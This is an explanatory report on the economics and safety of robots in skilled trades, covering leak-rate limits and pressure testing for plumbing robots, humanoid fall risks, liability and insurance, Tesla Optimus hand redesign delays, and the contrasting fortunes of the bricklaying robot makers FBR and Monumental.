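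Software updates complicate the proof further, because a new version may make better joints, but the company can't assume that the old test results still apply. It can keep some of the evidence by changing one part of the system at a time and repeating the tests that the change could affect.

### Why a pressure test changes the result

A pressure test is the cheapest way to relax the limit. The plumber closes off the new pipes, raises the pressure inside them and watches for a drop. If the test catches 95% of faulty joints, one in 20 becomes a hidden leak. The robot can then make 20 times as many faulty joints, one in 150 instead of one in 3,000, before it loses its $5 advantage. If it costs $100 to redo each joint that fails the test, the limit tightens to about one in 170.

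Many American plumbing codes already require new water pipes to hold at least their normal working pressure for 15 minutes before anyone covers them up, so a test like this need not add a step to the robot's job.

The 95% is an assumption and may not hold for a robot, because tests developed around plumbers' mistakes may miss mistakes that only robots make. Some faults also pass a test at first. An uncrimped fitting, for example, can hold for a while and then come apart. A robot can record the force it used on every joint, which would let a person check the few that look wrong. A robot electrician could record how tightly it had turned each screw, and a thermal camera could then show any hot connections with the circuit under load.

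### Why cutting the power does not make a humanoid safe

Pressing the emergency stop on an ordinary factory robot cuts the power to its motors and locks its brakes. The robot is bolted to the floor, so it stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If someone cuts the power, its joints go slack and it collapses. Locking the joints with brakes would not prevent a fall, because the stiffened robot could still topple over.

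If the centre of mass of the 61-kilogram Figure 03 is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases up to about 540 joules, as much energy as a 4-kilogram drill dropped from almost 14 metres. Agility's Digit 5 weighs more than twice as much. Either robot could also fall onto someone below it on a staircase.

Engineers can have the robot stand still with its power on, or kneel before the power goes off. Both require a working battery, sensors, computer and leg motors, and any of these may be the part that failed. Duplicating these parts adds weight and cost. A wide wheeled base can stay upright without power, but it can't climb stairs. Warehouses can keep people out of the robot's area, which is hard to do in an occupied house.

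Standing still can also be dangerous, for example if a robot is holding a lit blowtorch or supporting one end of a boiler. After its first stop, Cruise's car could likewise stay where it was or move. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash, but it was wrong with a person under the car. The industry calls the intended result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that this name overstates how safe the result is, since the term only means a stable stop, which is not necessarily the least dangerous one.

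Safety standards were written for machines that are safe when they lose power. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO projects commonly take about three years. The standard will apply to industrial workplaces, so robots in people's homes will need further rules. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) add in *Embodied AI* that current rules suit robots with fixed behavior better than robots that keep learning, since a test result may no longer describe a learning robot a month later. They also find the overlap between the European Union's AI Act and its machinery rules confusing.

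### Who pays for the leak

Responsibility was relatively easy to assign in Cruise's case because Cruise or GM owned every car, and Cruise also wrote the software and ran the service. A trade robot might involve a manufacturer, a separate software supplier, a remote supervisor and the plumbing firm that bought it. If a joint leaks, each could blame the others or the maker of the fitting.

The homeowner would normally seek compensation from the plumbing firm they hired. The firm could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer by showing that the robot was defective. Perlo and colleagues argue that highly autonomous robots need clearer liability rules, and give the example of a robot surgeon that removes a healthy organ. Until courts have decided some cases, a small firm risks paying for a fault that it could neither see nor correct. Renting the robot would help if the contract made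 the manufacturer responsible for the robot's mistakes.

Robots keep unusually good records. Investigators could reconstruct the Cruise accident to a fraction of a second, which is rarely possible when a plumber makes a bad joint. But if a robot's battery starts a fire, it may destroy the evidence, and Exponent warns that questions about the cause of such failures are rarely straightforward.

Licensing also keeps a person involved. Most American states require plumbers and electricians to hold a licence, and local inspectors check much of their work before the walls are closed. A licensed plumber might be allowed to supervise a robot much as they supervise an apprentice, but would still be responsible for its work. Checking every joint closely would use up much of the time the robot saves. Checking a sample is quicker, but makes sense only once the robot has a good record.

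Insurers need that record too. If a robot has made 3,000 joints without a leak, then by the shortcut above its true leak rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, an expected loss of $15 per joint. An insurer might charge less than this worst case, but even a third of it would cancel the $5 saving. After 30,000 joints without a leak, the worst case falls to $1.50 per joint. The first robots may therefore be expensive to insure even if they are very reliable, because they won't have made enough joints to prove it.

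A large company can carry the risk itself while it collects the data, but a small plumbing firm can't. Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on its safety research, and is setting up its insurance and claims handling in Europe with Allianz Partners before it starts service there. A robot maker could also work with insurers and offer contractors a robot with insurance included, which would be a good sign that the maker trusts its machine.

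### Mistakes that people can fix, and mistakes that people make

Some mistakes in trade work are easier to fix than a hidden leak. Someone can straighten a socket that a robot mounted crookedly, and if the robot cuts a pipe too short, the firm loses only a length of pipe. Robots can start with work like this, or with new buildings where the pipes stay visible until an inspector has tested them. The hard cases are injuries and hidden faults that get worse with time. Only some trade work carries these risks, but a firm can't easily send a robot to do the safe part of a house repair and a plumber to do the rest.

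A fair comparison also has to count human mistakes. A tired plumber may forget to tighten a fitting, and a human driver started the accident in San Francisco. If a robot's joints leaked less often than a plumber's, then by the same formula, one fewer leak in every 3,000 joints would be worth another $5 per joint. Waymo's record makes this a realistic hope, but it isn't guaranteed. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of workplace injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

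Software agents can also do irreversible harm, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, sending money to a criminal or publishing private data. The gap between offices and building sites is therefore smaller than it first appears. But an office can reduce these risks by keeping backups, running the agent on a copy of its files and requiring a person to approve each payment. A robot working in a kitchen has no backup to restore, so it has to practise on mock-ups or in simulation, and neither reproduces every old pipe it will meet.

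Companies can fix a robot's software quickly after a failure. Within a month of the accident, Cruise had written an update that would have kept its car still after the collision and installed it on its supervised test cars. A maker of plumbing robots could correct a bad crimping technique across its fleet just as quickly, but it would still have to find every joint its robots had already made that way and open the walls to replace them.

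## Tesla Optimus: why changing hardware takes years

Cruise corrected its driving software in less than a month because the new version ran on cars it already owned. A company whose robots' fingers wear out has to redesign the fingers, test them until they break, order new tools to make them and fit the new parts to every robot. Tesla has worked on a humanoid robot called Optimus since 2021, and problems with the hands have repeatedly delayed it. Tesla now expects to deliver the first robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

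### Five years of targets

| Date | Announcement or target | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Tesla announces Optimus | A performer in a robot suit danced on stage |
| September 2022 | Customers can order one in three to five years | A first prototype walked on stage |
| December 2023 | Second version, with new hands | Tesla showed it in a video |
| 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Tesla reportedly dropped the 2025 target |
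| October 2025 | Mass production by the end of 2026 | Early production only |
| January 2026 | First production line starts before the end of 2026 | The line was running by October |
| October 2026 | 20,000 robots a week, in a year or more | Open |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |

Tesla gave up on making 5,000 robots in 2025 mainly because of the hand design, according to reports cited by Longport. In October 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors to expect a production-ready prototype of the third version, V3, in early 2026. He also expected the hardware to keep changing, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

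One promise Tesla kept was its January 2026 plan to start its first Optimus production line within the year (Hawkins, 2026, *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*). It stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, and replaced them with the Optimus line. In October it announced that the line had produced its first production-quality humanoids, but said it would keep changing both the hardware and the manufacturing process (胡, 2026, *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, full statement in Chinese).

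Tesla does not publish how many robots it makes. Its latest quarterly report has a dash in place of a figure for Optimus's capacity (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). The best figures come from the news site The Information, summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla built a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, and wanted to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If "several hundred" means 400 and the rate stayed there, Tesla would build roughly 10,000 robots in 2026. If the rate climbed steadily to 1,000, the total would be about 16,000. Either total would be large for humanoids, but far short of 50,000.

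Most of these robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those in its factories work under supervision on tasks engineers have programmed. Tesla does not plan to sell V3, and the version it does plan to sell will have to pass stricter durability tests.

*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) covers Tesla's October earnings call, on which Musk described the remaining problems. Most of a production line for a million robots a year is in place, but reaching that rate will take at least a year because parts of the design are still changing. The AI, mechanics and durability all need work, and Tesla has to make sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. One of its engineers said the hand and the custom gears are among the hardest parts. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and survive constant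 use without healing as skin does.

At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said he expected a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. At the time of the meeting, Tesla had no revenue from Optimus, had not started taking orders and had not announced a price, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

Musk's oldest forecast may turn out to be the most accurate. If outside deliveries begin at the end of 2027, they will come about three months after the five years he mentioned in 2022. His forecasts that looked only a year or so ahead were much further off, probably in part because Tesla found many of the problems only when it tried to make the hands in quantity and use them for weeks.

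### From a drawing to a production line

A new robot hand goes through seven steps before it reaches customers in large numbers. Tesla does not publish its timetable or budget, so the figures below are assumptions, set at levels that would be ordinary for a precision product. They include a team of 30 people who cost $150,000 a week in total.

| Step | What happens | Weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
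| Design | Engineers choose motors, gears and materials and draw every part | 16 | $2.4 million |
| Prototype | A workshop cuts the parts for a few hands from solid metal and plastic | 8 | $1.5 million |
| Life testing | Machines open and close the hands until they fail | 14 | $2.5 million |
| Supplier qualification | Suppliers make samples, and engineers check that they are all alike | 10 | $2.0 million |
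| Tooling | Toolmakers produce the moulds, dies and fixtures for this design | 12 | $4.8 million |
| Pilot run | The factory builds 500 hands with the final tools | 8 | $2.7 million |
| Volume | The factory raises output as it fixes problems | 52 or more | Depends on output |

The first six steps take 68 weeks, or nearly 16 months, and cost about $16 million, but the time matters much more to Tesla than the money.

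Life testing is the hardest step to speed up. A hand that grips something every ten seconds for 4,000 hours a year makes 1.44 million grips. A test machine that grips every two seconds, day and night, makes that many in 33 days, so testing three years of use takes 100 days. Running the test much faster would heat the motors more than normal work does, and the hand might fail from the extra heat instead of wear. As with the robots at BMW, testing more hands at once would not reveal wear any sooner.

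Supplier qualification is unusually hard for Optimus because almost every part is new. Tesla (2026) said on its July earnings call that when it began making cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from companies that already made them. For Optimus, it had to develop suppliers from scratch or make the parts itself. The Information found that some suppliers could not maintain quality as orders grew, and that parts arrived at the assembly line misaligned.

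Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* that Musk says about 10,000 things have to go right and expects production to move at the pace of the slowest. If each independently had a 99.99% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all of them were ready would be only 37%. At 99.9% each, it would be about one in 22,000. Musk told shareholders that volume production is 10 to 100 times harder than designing the prototype, according to 克雷西 (2026) in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*.

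### Why a late change scraps the tooling

Companies rarely finish one step before starting the next. Tesla would lose months if it waited for every life test to end, so it makes sense to order moulds while it is still testing the hands. But if a hand fails in week 12 of a 14-week test, the moulds for the failed design may already exist.

Suppose each finger closes when a motor pulls a thin cable, called a tendon, through a channel in the plastic. The tendon frays, and the engineers choose a thicker one, which needs a wider channel. In injection moulding, a machine forces hot plastic into a steel mould, and a steel pin inside the mould forms the channel, so a wider channel needs a thicker pin. Toolmakers can cut steel away quite easily, but to add steel they have to weld it on or make a new piece. The finger may also have to be wider to keep its walls strong, which would change the knuckle,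 the soft outer skin and the fixtures that hold these parts during assembly.

The more robots a company plans to make, the more moulds it has to replace when the design changes. A line that makes 20,000 robots a week needs 40,000 hands. A mould that produces one part every 30 seconds for 120 hours a week makes 14,400, so the line needs three moulds for each part. If the hand has 60 moulded parts and a mould costs $50,000, the full set costs $9 million. If a thicker tendon meant changing a third of the parts, the company would have to scrap $3 million worth of moulds.

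The delay is worse, because new moulds take 12 weeks and the new finger then needs another 14-week life test, half a year in total. A factory making 1,000 robots a week could either stop and wait or keep building and end up with 26,000 robots that need new hands. At an assumed $3,000 a hand, replacing both hands on each robot would cost $156 million. Tesla therefore has a good reason to hold back output while the hand's design is still changing, even though most of the line is ready.

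### Figure's cheaper battery

A company that expects to change a part can machine it, cutting each one from a solid block. Editing the file that guides the cutting machine changes the design of the next part, but every part takes expensive machine time.

Figure switched from machining to die casting, stamping and moulding when it designed the battery for Figure 03. Die casting forces molten metal into a steel mould, and stamping presses sheet metal into shape. The new battery costs 78% less than Figure 02's. The new processes probably account for only part of the saving, because Figure also simplified the battery by giving nearly every part several functions. The company's first production line can make up to 12,000 robots a year.

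Tools pay for themselves once a company has made enough parts:

**Units needed to pay for the tools = tooling cost ÷ saving per unit**

Figure does not publish the prices. If the old battery cost $10,000, the new one would cost $2,200 and save $7,800. Tools worth $1 million would then pay for themselves after about 130 batteries, or four days of production at full capacity. Even if casting and moulding accounted for only half the saving, the tools would pay for themselves in eight days.

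In return, Figure has less freedom to change the battery. A better cell of a different size might need new dies for the casing. The torso might also have to change, because the casing is part of its structure. When Figure machined its parts, it could have made such a change in the next robot.

Moulds would also pay off quickly for the hand in the earlier example. If one set costs $3 million and moulding saves $1,000 per hand, 1,500 robots with two hands each would cover the cost. Tesla would build that many in about four weeks at 400 a week, so it could afford to replace its moulds several times a year. A company that makes 200 robots a year has to choose between expensive hands that are easy to change and cheap ones that it must keep for years.

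### A fleet of robots for practice

Tesla improved its driving software with data from millions of cars that customers had bought for other reasons. No such fleet of humanoids exists. Musk wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise a wide range of tasks in what Tesla calls an Optimus Academy.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, described Optimus's training on the July call. It first learns from factory workers doing their jobs, a dedicated team that records a relatively small number of high-quality demonstrations, and internet videos. The robots then attempt the tasks themselves and learn from their successes and failures, a method called reinforcement learning. He expects this practice to close the remaining gap between a human body and the robot's.

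Tesla has to build thousands of robots before it has one that is useful enough to sell. Building 10,000 would take 25 weeks at 400 robots a week, and building 20,000 would take 20 weeks at 1,000 a week.

The cost depends mostly on the price of a robot. In November Musk expected Optimus to cost about $30,000 at first and about $20,000 later, according to 快科技's *成本3万美元顶一辆车 特斯拉人形机器人擎天柱预计明年交付* (2026). The first few thousand may well cost more, because factories waste parts and time early in production, so the next table also includes a price of $100,000. The table assumes that each robot practises for 4,000 hours a year, that one person paid $40 an hour looks after ten robots, and that yearly repairs cost 20% of the purchase price.

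| Practice fleet | Robots | Staff | Repairs | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at $30,000 | $300 million | $160 million | $60 million | $520 million |
| 20,000 at $30,000 | $600 million | $320 million | $120 million | $1.04 billion |
| 10,000 at $100,000 | $1 billion | $160 million | $200 million | $1.36 billion |
| 20,000 at $100,000 | $2 billion | $320 million | $400 million | $2.72 billion |

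Tesla can afford this, though few robotics startups could. It spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the most expensive fleet in the table would cost in its first year. It also expected to invest about $20 billion in factories and equipment in 2026, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026).

With 85% uptime, 10,000 robots would produce 34 million hours of practice a year. Each hour would cost $15 with the $30,000 robots and $40 with the $100,000 ones. Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of data to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. At that rate, a year of practice would cover more than four million tasks. That figure is too high, because the eight hours were successful examples and an untrained robot fails most of the time.

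Fragile hands would make practice far more expensive. If a pair costs $6,000 and lasts a month, each robot uses $72,000 worth of hands a year, more than twice the price of a $30,000 robot. For 10,000 robots, that adds $720 million a year. Tesla's robots need hours of practice to become useful, so the company has to make the hands durable first or pay much more for each hour of practice.

Changing the hardware can also make old data less useful. Tesla has run into this with the Cybercab, its new two-seat robotaxi. Millions of other Teslas were already on the road, but the company still had to add steering wheels and pedals to some Cybercabs and drive them to collect data for the new chassis before it could deploy many Cybercabs. Changes to a robot's hand may matter even more, because a finger with a new shape or softer skin grips differently. What the robots learn about planning a task should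 carry over to a new hand, but some of what they learn about touch may not.

### How often the hardware changes

Tesla's second version of Optimus came 15 months after the first prototype. Small batches of V3 followed more than two years later, in spring 2026, after an interim version. Figure introduced Figure 02 in August 2024 and Figure 03 in October 2025, 14 months later. The leading AI companies released new models every few months in 2026, so they could make several attempts to correct a model's weakness in the time a robot maker took to replace one hand design.

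Software also reaches users faster once it is ready. In July Tesla's robotaxis were running early builds of version 15 of its driving software, and on 21 November the company began sending it to customers' cars in North America, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Those cars needed no new parts. A better robot hand helps only the robots built with it, unless the maker replaces the hands on existing ones.

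Robots for the trades would probably need several more hardware redesigns. A hand that lasts in Tesla's clean factories may fail in concrete dust, and one that survives dust may let in water when it repairs a pipe. If each failure leads to a new 68-week cycle, three cycles in a row take almost four years. Companies can shorten this by overlapping the cycles and testing for dust and water at the same time, but they will find some problems only on real building sites.

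### Can simulation and AI shorten the cycle?

In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without wearing anything out. Tesla plans to use simulation alongside physical robots. It has worked especially well for walking, where the main forces come from the robot's own weight and a fairly hard floor, but it works less well for hands, which depend more on friction and soft materials. Tesla would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a practice fleet if it believed simulation was enough.

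AI can also help engineers design the hardware. It is already very good at long technical tasks on a computer, so it could plausibly draw parts, check their strength and compare thousands of versions of a gear. But even if it reduced the 16 weeks of design to nothing, the other five steps before volume production would still take 52 weeks. AI would save more time by getting the design right the first time, because each late change adds half a year. Figure's battery team used computer models of heat flow and still needed about a year of modelling, physical tests and redesign to stop flames from leaving the pack. Better AI would shorten that work, but engineers would still have to set batteries on fire to test the design.

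Software updates can make existing hardware last longer, whereas ordinary tools only get worse with age. Tesla could teach Optimus to grip more gently, to use its weaker fingers less or to stop before a motor overheats. But better software eventually needs better hardware. Musk said in July that it would make sense at some point to put new computers into Tesla's older cars so they can run its latest driving software. Tesla plans to give Optimus a new chip, AI5, around April 2027, with about ten times the computing power of the current one. Robots that it builds before then may need the same kind of upgrade.

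### Unitree's faster pace

The best evidence that hardware can change quickly comes from China, where Unitree, the company behind the G1, introduced four humanoids in 26 months. It showed its first full-size humanoid, the H1, in August 2023 at around $90,000. The G1 followed in May 2024, starting at $16,000 (now $13,500), then the R1 in July 2025, starting at $5,900, and the full-size H2 in October 2025. Unitree designs many of its own motors and gearboxes, and Chinese suppliers of machined parts, circuit boards and batteries are nearby, so a new part can arrive within days.

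Unitree's record shows that robot makers don't always need more than a year between robots. The comparison with Tesla is uneven, though, because the four robots differ in size and purpose and don't replace one another. The cheapest versions of the G1 and R1 also lack working fingers, so Unitree could sell them without first solving the problem that has held up Optimus. Such robots suit universities and the inspection rounds that Tilbury Douglas gave its G1, but a plumber's robot needs working hands. Lambert thinks that the Chinese company XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla, and that both face the same problems with hands, durability and AI.

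AI and fast suppliers together could cut the cycle from 68 weeks to 30, if AI made design and prototyping almost instant and nearby suppliers cut qualification from ten weeks to four and tooling from 12 to four. Most of the 30 weeks would go to life testing, which means running hands until they break (14 weeks), and to a pilot run of the first few hundred hands (eight weeks).

A company could save another nine weeks by testing the hands for one year of use instead of three and replacing them every year. In the earlier example of a $100,000 robot that produces 1,133 human-equivalent hours a year, a new $6,000 pair every year would add about $5 to the cost of each hour. If each pair lasted only a month, replacements would add about $64, more than the roughly $43 an employer pays for an hour of an electrician's time.

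## Two bricklaying robots: Hadrian X and Monumental

Bricklaying should suit a robot better than plumbing because the same movement repeats thousands of times, the plan shows where every brick goes, and a crooked brick is easy to see. The Australian company FBR makes Hadrian X, a robot arm on a truck that can build the outside walls of a house in a day. No builder had completed a purchase by August 2026, and FBR was almost out of cash. Monumental, a Dutch company, makes small electric robots and charges builders for finished brickwork instead of selling them the machines. It had more than 150 robots by July 2026 and had just raised $32 million.

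### From a 1994 idea to nine Florida houses

Hadrian X took a long time to reach a building site. *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction* (Caballar, 2022) dates the idea to 1994 and engineer Mark Pivac's first prototype to 2005. The project stopped in 2008 because of the financial crisis and restarted in 2014, when construction was booming and bricklayers were scarce. Work on Hadrian X itself began in 2016.

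Hadrian X looks like a truck-mounted crane. It identifies each block, cuts it if necessary and passes it along the boom to a laying head, which glues it into place. The long boom sways in the wind, so the laying head corrects its position hundreds of times a second. Because a robot doesn't need bricks that fit in one hand, FBR designed its own blocks, 12 times the size of a standard brick.

| Date | Where | Blocks an hour |
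|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | A community centre in Byford, Western Australia | 174 on average, 228 in the best hour |
| February 2024 | A 751-block test structure | 330 |
| October 2025 | A 751-block test of the newest machine | More than 285 |

The first row comes from The Market Online, the second from FBR and the third from FBR's *Quarterly Report* (2025). The Byford blocks were FBR's own, while the 2024 test used American concrete blocks, so part of the increase may come from the change of block. FBR says 174 of its blocks replaced 800 ordinary bricks. The human record is 914 bricks in an hour, a pace nobody sustains all day.

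In 2024 FBR took a Hadrian to Florida for a trial with the investment arm of CRH, one of the world's largest building-materials companies. The robot built the outside walls of nine houses, and independent engineers confirmed that all nine met the building standards. It finished the walls of one house in a day with three people on site, according to Finance News Network's *FBR's bricklaying robot completes demonstration program* (2024).

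CRH then had 45 days to decide whether to enter a joint venture. It would have ordered 20 machines at $2 million each, backed by a $40 million loan, with up to 300 more to follow if the first ones performed well. The option expired on 17 February 2025 (FBR, 2025) without CRH taking it up. Four days later, FBR completed a house in Florida for PulteGroup, one of the largest American homebuilders. PulteGroup's chief operating officer praised the work in ShareCafe's *FBR completes first U.S. home using Hadrian X for PulteGroup*, but no order followed.

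The robot had passed its technical test, so CRH's decision probably had more to do with cost, demand or FBR's ability to deliver 20 machines. In the year to June 2025, FBR earned A$1.5 million in fees from CRH, less than the A$2.3 million it spent on its American deployment.

### A$204 million in losses

By June 2026 FBR had issued A$207 million in shares and lost A$204 million since its start, according to its *Appendix 4E & Unaudited Preliminary Financial Report* (2026). Its largest annual loss, A$83 million, came in the year CRH let the option lapse. Of that, A$52 million was a write-down of its assets, not cash spent that year. FBR then cut its staff costs by more than three quarters, and its loss fell to A$7.7 million the next year.

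None of FBR's revenue in the year to June 2026 came from building walls. Its *Appendix 4D Half year report* (2026) shows that A$528,661 came from selling spare trucks and A$22,897 from work for Samsung's shipbuilding company. FBR received A$5.6 million from a government tax incentive for research, about ten times as much as its customers paid.

FBR ended June with A$27,814 in the bank. It then borrowed A$700,000 in two loans, one from a director, at 2.5% interest a week, or A$17,500 a week. It also drew A$450,000 from an investor who can turn the debt into shares. The company expects its auditor to warn of significant doubt about whether it can continue operating.

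FBR has two of its latest Hadrians. One had to leave the United States because its temporary exemption from American vehicle and emissions rules was expiring. A smaller robot delivered in a van would not have this problem. FBR planned to upgrade that Hadrian for work in Western Australia and send the other to Melbourne. The company has also turned to other industries. Its first order for Mantis, a welding robot for heavy industry, is worth A$990,000, about an eighth of the price it now asks for a Hadrian.

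### Capital cost per block

A machine that does only one job has to recover its price from that job:

**Capital cost per block = price ÷ (years of service × laying hours a year × blocks an hour)**

If a $2 million Hadrian lasts five years, it costs $400,000 a year. At 330 blocks an hour and 500 laying hours a year, it lays 165,000 blocks a year, so the capital cost is $2.42 a block. At 1,500 hours a year, it falls to 81 cents.

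| Assumptions | 500 laying hours a year | 1,500 laying hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million, 330 blocks an hour | $2.42 | $0.81 |
| $2 million, 174 blocks an hour | $4.60 | $1.53 |
| $2 million borrowed at 15%, 330 blocks an hour | $3.62 | $1.21 |
| $5 million, 330 blocks an hour | $6.06 | $2.02 |

The third row uses the interest rate on a loan FBR had for leasing one of its robots. The fourth uses a higher asking price. FBR's *Quarterly Report* (2025) for the June quarter announced a non-binding agreement to sell one Hadrian to a builder in Darwin for A$7.8 million, or roughly US$5 million. FBR later assigned that machine to its own work in Melbourne and signed another non-binding agreement at the same price with a builder in New South Wales. The $2 million price would have applied to an order of 20, so it may have depended on savings from making several at once.

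These figures can be judged against the cost of a mason. Suppose a mason costs $43 an hour, the figure used earlier for an electrician, and shares a $30-an-hour helper with another mason. If the mason lays 150 concrete blocks in an eight-hour day, each block costs about $3.10 to lay.

Hadrian also needs people and repairs. Laying a 2,000-block house would take about six hours, and three people paid $40 an hour for the full day add 48 cents a block. Yearly maintenance at 10% of the machine's price adds $1.21 a block if it works 500 hours a year, or 40 cents if it works 1,500. In total, a block laid by the $2 million machine costs about $4.10 at 500 hours, which is more than the mason costs, and $1.70 at 1,500 hours, which is much less.

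The machine breaks even at around 700 laying hours, or 115 houses, a year. Using the full 1,500 hours would take about 250 houses a year, so a new foundation would have to be ready every working day, close enough for the truck to reach overnight. A large developer in Florida might manage that, but few other builders could. If the machine cost $5 million, it would have to build about 290 houses a year to break even, more than one every working day.

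FBR's actual contracts are far smaller. FBR's *Quarterly Report* (2026) announces a binding agreement with AMOVEO, which must buy at least 5,400 square metres of wall in Victoria over two years. At its record pace of 36 square metres an hour, the newest Hadrian could lay that in 150 hours, or 75 a year. AMOVEO will pay A$400,000–450,000, including blocks and glue, or A$74–83 (about US$50) a square metre. If a $2 million Hadrian did no other work, its capital cost alone would be $148 a square metre.

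The contract may still be worthwhile. FBR has already paid for the machine, so any job that brings in more than it spends on materials, staff and transport improves the company's finances. AMOVEO may also order more. Small Caps reports a separate, non-binding plan for about 200 homes in a year that would combine Hadrian's walls with factory-made kitchens, bathrooms or other service rooms.

### What else a wall needs

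The calculation compares only laying the blocks. Before Hadrian arrives, someone has to pour a level foundation and deliver the right blocks. A Florida block wall also needs steel bars and concrete inside some of the blocks to resist hurricanes, beams over the doors and windows, and a coat of render. Then other trades fit the roof, windows, pipes and cables.

A builder therefore saves less time than the robot's speed suggests, as with the ceiling drill. Suppose a crew of masons takes a week to build the walls and the whole house takes six months. A robot that builds the walls in a day saves four working days, about 3% of the schedule, or none if the roofers can't come early.

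In response, FBR plans to start a building business called Hadrian Homes, which would build houses from groundworks to completion in under 100 days. FBR could then schedule the other trades around the robot, but it would need money for land or building work while it is borrowing by the week. Western Australia's government turned down FBR's application for funding.

### Why builders rarely buy machines like this

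Many builders and their subcontractors have thin profit margins. A hypothetical masonry contractor with $3 million in yearly sales and a 5% margin makes $150,000 a year. A $2 million robot would cost more than 13 years of profit. Fortune (2024) reports that construction companies often refused to buy earlier bricklaying robots that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far less than a Hadrian.

Demand for housing also rises and falls, as FBR learned in 2008. A contractor without enough work can stop hiring bricklayers but still has to make the payments on a robot. A $2 million machine financed over five years at 15% interest costs almost $600,000 a year.

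The Robot Report notes that a dozen or more subcontractors may work on one site. The masonry subcontractor would have to buy a bricklaying robot, but much of the benefit of a faster wall would go to the main contractor. A main contractor that bought one would need it for only a few days on each house, so the robot would often sit idle unless the contractor built a great many houses.

Unclear liability also deters buyers, and it is already a problem for a robot that joins pipes. Jose Luis Blanco, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, asked in Fortune (2019), "If there's an accident, who is at fault?"

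### Monumental's small machines

Salar al Khafaji and Sebastiaan Visser founded Monumental in 2021, after selling a software company to Palantir. Construction Enquirer (2024) reports that Monumental finished its first large project, a 15-metre façade for an office and warehouse building, in 2023. The company raised $25 million in early 2024 and another $32 million in July 2026. *Dutch Monumental raises $32m led by Khosla to put more bricklaying robots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its robots had by then built the walls of more than 100 homes in the Netherlands and Britain. The company planned its first American trials for later that year.

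Monumental's robots work in teams of three. IO+'s *How Monumental taught robots to think like masons* describes one robot laying bricks and mortar while the other two bring it supplies, with fixed sensors around the site tracking their positions. The robots run on electricity, so they need somewhere to charge.

Contractors hire Monumental as they would any other bricklaying firm. Scottish Construction Now's *Robot bricklayers set for UK trial amid labour shortages* gives an expected price of about £1 a brick, similar to what bricklayers charge. Al Khafaji says one supervisor can manage each machine and need not be a qualified bricklayer. If so, a firm could expand without hiring more bricklayers. According to Bricks & Bytes, contractors currently use the robots mostly where they can't find enough bricklayers.

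People still do some skilled work on these walls. Sumability's *Bricklaying Robots Work Alongside Humans to Revolutionize Construction* lists smoothing the mortar, finishing the joints and fitting the metal ties that hold the outer wall to the inner one. It also gives a price of $25,000 per robot, which Monumental has not confirmed.

An earlier issue of Bricks & Bytes put the cost of laying a brick at €1.20–1.50 for a person and €0.80–1.00 for Monumental. If the lower range is Monumental's own cost and it charges the same as people, it keeps €0.20–0.70 a brick. But the newsletter's later article says the company has not disclosed its revenue, its margin, how often its robots break down or how fast they work.

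Many of the robots seem to have done little work so far. A fleet of 150 makes 50 teams of three, so 100 homes is an average of two per team. Monumental has also built other things, including a school, and many of the robots may be new. Still, a team working steadily for a year should finish more than two houses.

### Moving the risk to the robot maker

A builder that pays by the brick doesn't have to raise $2 million for a robot, repair it or keep it busy. If the robot breaks down, the builder may lose time but pays only for the finished part of the wall. Equipment World describes this as removing the financial and technical risk of owning the equipment. That risk moves to the robot maker, which has to pay for the machines before it earns anything from them and loses money if they stand idle.

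The maker is often better placed to carry it, for the same reasons that builders rent cranes. A builder that needs a robot for 100 hours a year could never justify buying one, but 15 such builders could keep it busy for 1,500 hours. The maker knows the machine best, can repair it most cheaply, and can spread the cost of a bad month at one site over all the others.

Sharing machines among builders doesn't protect the maker from a housing slump, because all its customers cut back at the same time. If laying hours fell by half, the capital cost per brick would double just as bricklayers became easier to find and cheaper to hire. Monumental's investors, rather than its customers, would take the loss.

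FBR also sells finished walls, under the name Wall as a Service, so Monumental's payment model doesn't explain why the two companies have fared so differently. FBR carried the capital risk itself, and its shareholders have lost most of their money. The Hadrian's size made that risk much greater. Monumental's fleet of 150 robots would have cost $3.75 million at $25,000 each, less than two Hadrians at the CRH price.

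### Are smaller machines cheaper, or only cheaper to try?

If both work the same hours, Monumental's robots may have no advantage over Hadrian in capital cost. The next table assumes that a Monumental team costs $75,000, lasts five years like Hadrian and lays 60 bricks an hour, which is about a bricklayer's pace and enough for about one square metre of ordinary brickwork. The Hadrian column uses the rate from the 330-block test, about 27 square metres of American block wall an hour.

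| | Hadrian X | Monumental team |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $2 million | $75,000 |
| Wall built in 500 hours | 13,600 m² | 500 m² |
| Capital cost at 500 hours a year | $29 per m² | $30 per m² |
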